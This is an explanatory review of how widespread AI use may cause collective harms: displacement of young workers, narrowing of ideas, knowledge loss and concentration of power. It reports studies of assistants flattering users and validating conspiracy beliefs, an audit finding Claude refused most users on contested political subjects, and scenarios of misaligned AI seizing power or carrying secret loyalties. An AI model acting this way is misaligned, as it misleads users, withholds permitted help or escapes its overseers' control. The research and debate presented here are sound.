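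Other people may also spend the money. Of the 50 that a firm used to pay its worker, 20 now goes to the owner and 30 to the AI supplier. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the owners' spending cannot close the gap in a case like this one, because 30 is still missing even if owners spend all of their 20 on the firms' products. But that 30 is the AI supplier's income, which appears in their model only as a cost. If the supplier's staff and shareholders also spent all of it on the firms' products, sales would not fall.

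The trap therefore arises only if the people who now receive the money save more of it than the workers did, or spend it elsewhere. That is easy to imagine for one town or industry, especially since owners tend to spend a smaller share of their income than workers. It is harder to establish for a whole economy, where a central bank can also cut interest rates when spending is weak. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. But the income from AI is also spent in many industries.

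Lower wages do not stop firms from replacing workers until the wage is close to 30, when workers earn little more than the machine costs. At a wage of 40, replacing a worker saves only 10, but a firm that acts alone still gains 9.6. If all the firms replace workers, each still loses 30.

In the fuller model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms choose how much to automate. As long as displaced workers recover less than their old income, competing firms generally automate more than is best for them as a group. With one illustrative set of numbers, they automate twice as much as is best. If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, because each firm receives only a small share of the workers' extra spending.

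When AI produces more than the workers it replaces, firms are keener to automate, since each hopes to take customers from its rivals. When they all automate, none gains market share. But customers get lower prices, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare leaves this benefit out.

In the model, profits fall alongside mass layoffs, which would be odd if AI were only cutting costs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not reached the scale needed for the trap, which they present as a vulnerability that could matter later. The case for harm from missing insurance and slow re-employment is stronger, because it needs no assumption about who spends the money.

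### Fewer young people hired

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Announcements like this are weak evidence compared with payroll records, because a company that hired too many people may prefer to attribute the layoffs to AI.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do. They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

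Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, and rose by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

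This happened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Basic pay hardly changed. The people who lost out were therefore mostly applicants, such as school leavers who were not hired as clerks.

Some of the evidence points to AI in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic on whether people ask its model Claude to do a task or to help with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do the task, but did not show the same decline where they mostly ask for help. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

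But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and the gap shrinks when the comparison controls for some of these differences. The table shows employment growth in the most exposed group of occupations minus growth in the least exposed group, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026. The data come from a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 35–40 |
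|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | +0.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −1.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | +1.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | +1.4 |

The last figure for young workers is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Controlling for degrees makes the biggest difference. This may be because the pandemic disrupted young people's education, in which case leaving out the control wrongly attributes the effects of that disruption to AI. Or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's real effect.

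The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and their relative decline began in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the gap has moved by about 30 percentage points since that peak, 13 of which reversed the boom. But the decline continued for more than three years after the boom had been reversed, which a return to normal would not explain.

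The gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only 2 in a national Census Bureau survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Large firms make up a bigger share of ADP's sample than of the economy, so some young people may have found similar work at smaller firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them.

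Other studies disagree about what happened outside that sample. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note from Stanford, contrasts two of them. A study by Johnston and Makridis associates exposure to AI with rising employment across whole sectors, while one by Tucker finds that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's release. Some of the trends in Tucker's data may be older than ChatGPT. An immediate fall in hiring is also difficult to attribute to AI, since few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

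Hiring can fall without raising unemployment, because people who miss one job may take another. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined US survey data for June to August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The study could not measure whether graduates settled for worse jobs than they would otherwise have had.

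*Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment across the whole economy in October 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

Hiring fewer junior workers could cause harm later even if everyone finds some job now. A firm that stops taking trainees saves the cost of teaching them and can still recruit experienced staff trained elsewhere. If every firm does the same, experienced staff will eventually run short. The economist J.C. Punongbayan raises this worry about Philippine outsourcing in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) and recommends paid apprenticeships.

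### Firms with AI and firms without it

If AI is displacing workers, the effect might appear first at the firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and customer support. They linked the answers to official monthly records, then compared how pay and hours changed for workers who used chatbots and those who did not.

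One study ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Even people who used chatbots every day did not earn or work measurably more or less. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer people overall or fewer people at the start of their careers.

Work had changed more than pay. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with chatbot initiatives reported entirely new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot had written. Some of these tasks exist because chatbots make mistakes, so more reliable chatbots might require fewer people to do them.

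Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment was falling in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States, but that firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving the fall. The pattern in France is similar. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

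These results count against the simplest explanation, that firms buy AI and then need fewer people. One alternative is that something other than AI, such as remote work, has reduced junior hiring. Another is that AI also affects firms that do not use it, which might lose business to a rival with AI or delay hiring because they expect to buy AI next year. A comparison between users and non-users misses any effect that affects both groups equally.

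The 100 firms show how badly such a comparison can mislead. Suppose 50 of them have replaced a worker. Each of those 50 is 5 worse off than before, and each of the others is 25 worse off. A researcher who compared the two groups would correctly find that firms with AI did 20 better, and might conclude that automation was good for profits, although every firm had lost. The researcher would still see that the automating firms employed fewer people. The Danish study is therefore good evidence that chatbots had not directly displaced many workers by the end of 2024, but it provides little evidence about effects that all firms share.

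The Danish records also end in December 2024, before the American gap for young workers widened between July 2025 and June 2026.

### Call centres

Customer support is a good place to look for displacement because companies all over the world buy it and chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier.

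In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, call-centre jobs have stalled or declined while other office jobs have kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely cause. Changes specific to call centres other than AI, such as customers doing more for themselves on apps, could also explain the difference, and Revelio Labs says only that the decline coincided with the rise of chatbots.

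Contact-centre and business-process companies in the Philippines added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times. These figures cover more than call centres and stop before the latest global declines, but employment can also grow in one country while it falls worldwide. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, and some of their work may have moved to Manila. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI helps with language. If so, the same technology could eliminate a job in Ohio and create one in the Philippines.

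Growth in the Philippine industry doesn't rule out that AI has displaced workers there. Punongbayan points out that firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation. He cites a study in which AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, a company with the same number of calls would need about 13% fewer staff. It would keep them all only if cheaper service brought in enough extra work. The industry has lowered its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, though Punongbayan thinks this is partly because the original target was too ambitious.

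The standard argument about pecuniary externalities assumes that people who lose this work find something comparable. Revelio Labs' figures for middle-income countries cast some doubt on this. Of the call-centre workers who moved to other jobs, only 10.8% went into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, and most of them took a pay cut, like the clerk who went from 50 to 45. The figures do not show how many people found no job.

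## Narrower beliefs and ideas

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, a question The New York Times had once put to nine writers. All five models mainly argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but not aim for total sterility. Two of the nine writers said something similar, while others wrote about hand washing, advertising, religious ritual or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures. The models' answer is sensible, and any one writer could have used it without complaint, but if all nine had used it, readers would have seen only one argument.

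Homogenization is the loss of variety that occurs when people rely on similar systems. It is a property of a group, so it can't be seen in a single essay. Measuring it requires some idea of how varied the group would otherwise have been.

Narrowing can take three forms. People may use similar wording, such as the same stock phrases in their cover letters. They may have similar ideas, as when every essay recommends moderate hygiene. Institutions may also make the same decision about the same person, so that when one employer misjudges an applicant, the others reject them too. These effects can occur separately. For example, two essays can share most of their phrases but reach opposite conclusions, and employers can all reject the same applicant in differently worded letters.

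AI could also push people apart. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe assistants that agree with each user, making everyone surer of what they already thought. This can happen at the same time as homogenization. Suppose the residents of a town have twenty different reasons for or against a proposed bypass. If they all ask a chatbot to help make their case, each side may end up relying on just two reasons, leaving four in the debate, while both sides become more certain.

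### Better judges, worse majorities

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the bypass would reduce traffic. Each is right 60% of the time on questions like this, and they err independently, so one resident's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least 51 residents are wrong, and on average about 40 are.

Now every resident adopts the same AI model, which is right 80% of the time. No resident makes a mistake by trusting it, because it is more reliable than their own judgement. But they all vote the same way, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time, and the town gets the answer wrong ten times as often as before.

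Most of the damage occurs well before everyone uses the model, as long as the remaining residents still err independently.

| Residents who follow the model | How often the average resident is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 30 | 66% | 81% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

Thirty followers are enough to do this because, when the model is wrong, at least 51 of the other 71 residents have to be right, and on average only about 43 are.

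Real residents don't err independently even without AI, since they read the same newspaper and talk to each other. If false rumours misled all of them on 15% of questions, the majority would be right at most 85% of the time without the model. Adopting it would then lower the majority's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, instead of 18. The drop is also smaller if residents use different models. With five equally popular models, each right 80% of the time and erring independently, the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

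People may also converge because they have all found the right answer. A model that was right 99% of the time would be more accurate than both the original majority and each resident. The group loses only when something, such as a vote, pools its members' judgements. A resident deciding which medicine to take is better off being right 80% of the time.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a single algorithm could combine all the information that separate ones would have used, and so match or beat them. In the town, a model that collected the 101 residents' judgements and reported the majority view would be right 98% of the time. But this would only work if the residents kept forming their own judgements, and each would have less reason to do so.

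### Employers that share a ranking

A shared tool can also make a group worse off even without a vote. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms competing to hire.

In a simplified version, two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding. The firms choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available. A firm's own recruiters rank the outstanding applicant first half the time. A vendor's algorithm does so 70% of the time, but gives both firms the same list. Any list that doesn't rank her first ranks her too low for either firm to reach.

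If both firms use their recruiters, one of them hires her 75% of the time, because the second firm to choose sometimes spots her when the first misses her. Each firm has a 37.5% chance of hiring her. A firm that switches to the algorithm raises its own chance to 52.5% and cuts its rival's to 32.5%. The rival can then raise its chance to 35% by switching too. But both firms now have the same list, so if it misses her, neither hires her. Her chance of a job falls to 70%, and both firms are worse off than when they used recruiters.

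Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each list's first choice is better on average than its second. Second, a firm choosing second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. They define "welfare" as the total quality of the people hired, so the result leaves out effects on the applicants.

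In the simplified version, the loss occurs only if the algorithm finds the outstanding applicant between 67% and 75% of the time. Below 67%, one firm would do better to keep its recruiters, and above 75%, the shared list would beat two separate teams. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

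When employers share a more accurate hiring tool, each can make fewer mistakes while more qualified applicants are left without any offer. Suppose qualified applicants apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers err independently, all three reject one qualified applicant in a thousand. Then all three buy a tool that wrongly rejects only 5%, but rejects the same people everywhere. Each employer now makes half as many mistakes, but the number of qualified applicants rejected by all three rises from one in a thousand to 50 in a thousand.

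*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. The three employers with the shared tool would score 400.

In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. They expected the same of systems built on one foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, but the results were mixed and depended on how the model was adapted. Real employers also look for different things and can weigh a tool's ranking against other information. Some overlap in rejections is justified, since every law firm should reject an applicant who has not passed the bar exam.

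### How alike the models are

The five models in the town help only if they make different mistakes. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much models differ on requests with no single right answer. They chose 100 such requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They used software to score how close the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request scored above 0.8 on average. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from one company wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

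It is hard to tell from these scores alone how similar the ideas were. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two metaphors about time will score higher because they share a subject. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas clearly differ, as when one compares time to a river and another to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after allowing for the similarity that comes from answering the same request.

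Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90% of the metaphors about time mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often people today would do so.

Kim and colleagues compared models with people, using 195 New York Times debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, against 3.4% of the models'. This probably overstates the difference between models and ordinary people, because the newspaper invited its writers, and editors have a reason to invite people who disagree.

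Asking the models for varied answers made their arguments much more diverse, with 45% to 82% of the main arguments unique, depending on the model. But a typical model still covered only about half of the human arguments, and nearly every argument that all five models missed came from a single writer. Users can therefore get more variety by asking for it, but probably not the most unusual views.

### What people write with AI help

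Experiments suggest that similar answers from models often lead people to produce similar work, even though people can reject or rewrite what a model suggests. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but also more like one another, as *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) recounts. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* pools the results of many studies and finds a small but statistically significant effect, which is stronger when the task restricts what people can suggest.

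AI help can also change what people argue. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But the heavy users chose to rely on the model, and they may have cared less about the question to begin with.

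A second test avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had three models revise them in response to an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had been small and changed the essays in different ways. The models made bigger changes and moved the essays in a common direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar.

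Users' own opinions may also change. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and others, in which people who wrote with an opinionated model moved their stated views towards the model's.

This matters most where an institution wants separate opinions. At one machine-learning conference in 2026, models wrote or heavily edited about 21% of the peer reviews, according to an analysis that Abdulhai and colleagues cite. Those reviews scored papers a point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear or significant. A conference that sends a paper to three reviewers gains less from the third if all three use the same model.

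Wording may converge more than ideas do. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve the same data problem. These programs often need an arbitrary number to start their random choices, and many programmers use 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% in May 2026. Variable names and routine steps also became more alike, but the trend in how competitors approached the problem did not change significantly.

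Burtch suggests that people leave the details to a model and choose the approach themselves. If so, approaches will stay varied only as long as people keep choosing them. Kaggle competitors have an unusually good reason to choose their own approach, because a standard solution rarely wins. Someone drafting a complaint to the council has less reason to, and may be willing to let the model decide what to complain about.

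Evidence from whole websites is harder to interpret. An earlier study by Liu suggested that conservatives' Reddit comments, but not liberals', became more alike after late 2022. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined 6 million Reddit comments and found that the similarity score depended heavily on comment length. When Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the apparent difference between the two groups remained. Length also accounted for an apparent convergence of answers on technical question-and-answer sites after ChatGPT's release.

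According to figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), researchers who use AI publish three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations as other researchers, but AI adoption reduces the range of topics studied by about 5%. Productive researchers may be more likely to use AI, so the first two figures don't show how much it helps them. The range of topics may narrow because AI is most useful where there is already plenty of data, and research moves towards those topics.

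### Training on approval

Developers commonly train an assistant by asking people which of two answers they prefer, training a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjusting the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This can make the assistant's answers less varied even if every rater is sincere and the predictions are accurate.

Suppose 60% of readers like stories with hopeful endings and 40% like bleak ones. An assistant that doesn't know who is asking could write hopeful endings 60% of the time and bleak ones 40% of the time, but readers would then get the ending they prefer only 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always wrote hopeful endings. Training on approval therefore favours always writing the hopeful ending. Most readers who prefer bleak endings will still think the story is fine, and none of them will see that everyone else got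 a hopeful ending too.

In practice, developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its earlier behaviour, so the narrowing is less extreme. But Kim and colleagues found that evaluators of human preference favoured common arguments over rare ones, which would push training towards a narrower range of ideas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that safety training suppresses controversial answers, and that training models to reach verifiable answers can reduce the variety of their reasoning. They expect companies that sell AI for research to want more variety, but see less demand for it in government, law and everyday conversation.

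Training on approval can push an assistant towards one answer for everybody when it knows nothing about the user. An assistant that knows who is asking can instead be pushed towards the answer that user already favours. This is good for fiction, because every reader can get the ending they like, but a user who asks whether their boss is persecuting them may most like to hear that they are right. Researchers call the tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*.

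### Agreement with each user

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for conversations in which people might be giving up their own judgement. It used software to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed. In some, Claude told users that ordinary coincidences proved a conspiracy against them.

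Milder cases were more common when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write complete messages to their partners and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later returned and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

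Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. That fits the worry about training on user approval, although the users who leave feedback may not be typical.

These are weak examples of harm from systems that work properly, because most of the harm falls on the person in the conversation, and an assistant that confirms a delusion has arguably failed its user. The scripted messages are a better example, because each may suit its sender, but if many people send them, partners learn less about the sender from a thoughtful apology, much as employers came to learn less about a freelancer from a tailored letter.

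Some evidence suggests that assistants also adapt to users' politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with scripted users who differed only in the political identity they revealed. On contested subjects, Claude refused most users, while Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. The assistants did accommodate users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

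Different groups might also use different assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which political identity predicted which model people chose. In a separate test, paired models trained on user feedback diverged on 12% to 41% of survey questions with large partisan gaps, none of which had been in their training. In a simulation that combined the two effects, the models moved further apart. If this happened in practice, people who shared a model could become more alike while the country became more divided.

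Similar fears about earlier technology proved exaggerated. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that recommendation algorithms had little effect on political separation compared with other influences, and that people were more separated in their offline social lives than online. They think chatbots could have a stronger effect because they respond to each user's doubts and increasingly remember past conversations. But the same abilities would let an assistant explain an opponent's argument in terms the user cares about, or point out uncertainty where the user sees none. This could reduce polarisation if companies find that users will accept it.

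In the corrected Reddit data, Liu and Shu found that the conservative and liberal camps became more alike between 2019 and 2022, then stopped converging before ChatGPT came out. That timing makes it hard to attribute the convergence to chatbots.

### Fewer people finding things out

Even if assistants gave excellent and varied advice, people who relied on them might contribute less to shared knowledge. Suppose a gardener's tomatoes are dying. An hour of research would be worth 5 to her and would take time and effort she values at 4, so she does it. She also posts what she learns on a forum, where it is worth 1 to each of 20 other gardeners. Then she gets an assistant whose advice is worth 3 to her and takes no effort. Research would now add only 2, so she stops doing it. She is better off by 2, but the other gardeners lose 20 in total.

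*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when a whole community does this. Good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how blight spreads, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how damp the garden is. People acquire both through the same effort, but only the general part is useful to others. An assistant that advises people on their own situation gives them less reason to make that effort. Each generation then adds less to the general knowledge that the next one needs. With less general knowledge to build on, effort helps less, so people make even less of it.

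In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, general knowledge eventually disappears if AI advice is accurate enough and people sharply cut their effort to learn. Improving the advice can therefore raise people's welfare up to a point and then lower it. Acemoglu and colleagues consider making advice deliberately less precise to keep people learning. By contrast, tools that help people share what they have learned always make them better off in the model.

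*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that the collapse is unlikely if curiosity, professional standards or institutional duties keep people learning after an assistant has met their immediate needs. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI systems produce new knowledge themselves, where general knowledge can still fall a long way but does not disappear.

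Early evidence supports the mechanism more than the predicted collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and in the parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can most easily replace. People may have already answered some of the missing questions many times, so losing those would matter little. If programmers had stopped posting solutions to new problems, that would be more worrying.

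Several assistants that draw on different communities might preserve some of what a single one would lose. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model to compare systems that learn from local or specialised information with one that learns from everybody. In the model, replacing the specialised systems with the general one makes people worse informed about at least one subject. An assistant that learned only from gardeners in one wet valley might know little about cacti, but it would be less likely to repeat advice about tomatoes that works only in dry places.

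## Concentration of power

Suppose a welfare ministry employs 1,000 officers to decide disability claims, then buys an AI system that can do the work of 950 of them. The system follows the ministry's instructions, makes fewer mistakes than the officers and resists hackers. Claimants get faster answers. But the purchase also shifts power in three ways.

The minister gains power, because the system carries out instructions that some officers would have questioned, refused or reported to a newspaper. The officers lose the ability to halt payments by striking, which had given ministers a reason to listen to them. The company that built the system also gains some influence over how the ministry treats people, since its rules for the model affect the answer a claimant gets when she asks how to sue the government.

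A minister could deliberately exploit an obedient AI system, and that danger depends on who is in command. The officers can lose their leverage without anyone intending it, which makes this loss the clearest case of aggregate harm. The loss in one ministry has little effect on a country's balance of power, but other employers may be buying similar systems. How much the company's rules matter depends on how many suppliers the ministry can choose from and whether it can change the rules.

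### Obedience to whoever is in command

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that making AI systems more obedient may reduce one danger and increase another. The paper considers artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical systems that are better than people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned system of this kind might seize power, because power would help it achieve almost any goal. An aligned system would do what its operators wanted, so operators who wanted to rule would find it more useful than a system that ignored instructions.

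Suppose a misaligned system has a 10% chance of taking over, and an aligned system has a 4% chance of helping someone else take over. The table shows how the takeover risk changes as developers get better at alignment.

| Chance that the system is aligned | Risk of takeover by AI | Risk of takeover by people using AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 90% | 1% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 4% | 4% |

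With these invented numbers, better alignment is worth having, but most of the remaining risk comes from people. If the 10% and the 4% were swapped, better alignment would increase the total risk.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off is inevitable. For example, a developer could train a system to refuse an order to cancel an election, though anyone who controlled the training could remove the refusal. But they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. Giving more people access would end the monopoly, but it would not clearly help, because any of those people could then try to subjugate the rest.

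A coup is the extreme case. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove an obstacle to seizing power, the need for many people to cooperate. Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 soldiers and officials to carry it out, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the order needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real soldiers' decisions depend on what their comrades do, so the true figures would differ, but a plot with fewer participants has fewer people who might stop it.

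Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties, where a system appears to serve a government but serves someone who tampered with its training. Such a system is not well secured, so it falls outside the argument about aggregate harm, but a military system that openly obeys the president could be both faithful and secure.

A coup is only a borderline case of aggregate harm. Someone plans it, and stopping that person would usually prevent it, so it is better described as misuse. But the conditions that make a coup possible can be an aggregate effect. An army might replace its drivers with AI, the police their dispatchers and a television station its technicians, each to save money. Together they would have removed many of the people whose refusal could stop a coup, although none of these organizations meant to help one.

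### Gradual disempowerment

The officers' loss of leverage is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They start from the observation that societies serve people tolerably well. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that wars and pollution are clear exceptions, but that over time the human population has grown and people have become richer and lived longer. Voting and consumer choice help to keep societies this way, and so does the need of firms and governments for human work and thought, a need that AI could remove.

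Firms would first use AI to do the work and then to make the decisions. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI system and sees the share price plummet because the system had the better strategy. Directors would soon learn not to overrule it. Most people would also have less money to spend as their wages shrank. If households' share of all spending fell from 70% to 20%, with the rest going to chips, power stations and data centres, firms would have much less reason to make things that people want.

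In the past, beliefs that stopped people from working or raising children tended to lose ground, because the groups that held them did badly. If AI does the work, this undesigned cultural safeguard weakens, because a society can adopt such a belief and stay rich. AI systems may also produce most of what people read and watch. A media company that uses them to make addictive programmes will take viewers from one that makes better programmes, and over time viewers may come to prefer the addictive ones.

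Governments need people's taxes, labour and military service, and have to offer something in return. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, including 70 from taxes on workers' pay and spending. A month-long general strike would cost it about 6. If AI companies instead paid 90 and workers 10, the same strike would cost it less than 1. Citizens would still have their votes, but they would have less leverage if the government postponed an election.

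People may also find official decisions harder to challenge when AI systems make them. A court can cross-examine an official who refuses a benefit, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that an AI system's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision. A system can also handle millions of cases, compared with hundreds for an official, so nobody can review each one properly. Better tools for interpreting models would help auditors check the stated reasons, but trade secrecy may still prevent auditors from examining the model at all.

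When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others as a result. Companies that receive most of the income can lobby for laws that suit them. Governments can use AI to influence what people believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier causes of concentrated power because it could weaken people's economic, political, military and cultural leverage all at once, so that they could not use one kind to make up for losing another. In the past, when a rich elite captured a government, the threat of unrest could restore some balance, and when a government built up its police, it still needed workers.

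This can happen without anyone conspiring. The first firms and politicians to rely on AI benefit, others copy them, and anyone who holds back loses customers or elections. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. They think it could end in human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and would no longer have the power to demand them.

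### The comparison with oil states

The nearest existing example may be the *rentier state*, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI that can replace workers would create similar incentives. An oil state can neglect its schools because its income hardly depends on what its citizens can do, and a state that lived on AI profits could do the same. Drago and Laine fear that today's power structures would become permanent, leaving people born without wealth no way to rise, but they do not think this is inevitable.

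The evidence that oil harms democracy is stronger than the evidence that it harms the economy. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, writes that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the claim that oil and gas production necessarily crowds out manufacturing. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 position paper, overstates the economic harm when it groups Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia spends much of its oil money on jobs and services for its citizens, but they cannot vote their rulers out.

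According to research that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite, states funded by natural resources consistently have weaker democratic accountability than states funded by broad taxation. Nusrat Molla, a researcher at Princeton's Andlinger Center, gives the usual explanation, that people have less incentive to demand accountability from a government that doesn't need to tax them. Molla also says researchers agree that strong institutions are needed to prevent this "resource curse", but that many studies suggest resource wealth weakens those institutions.

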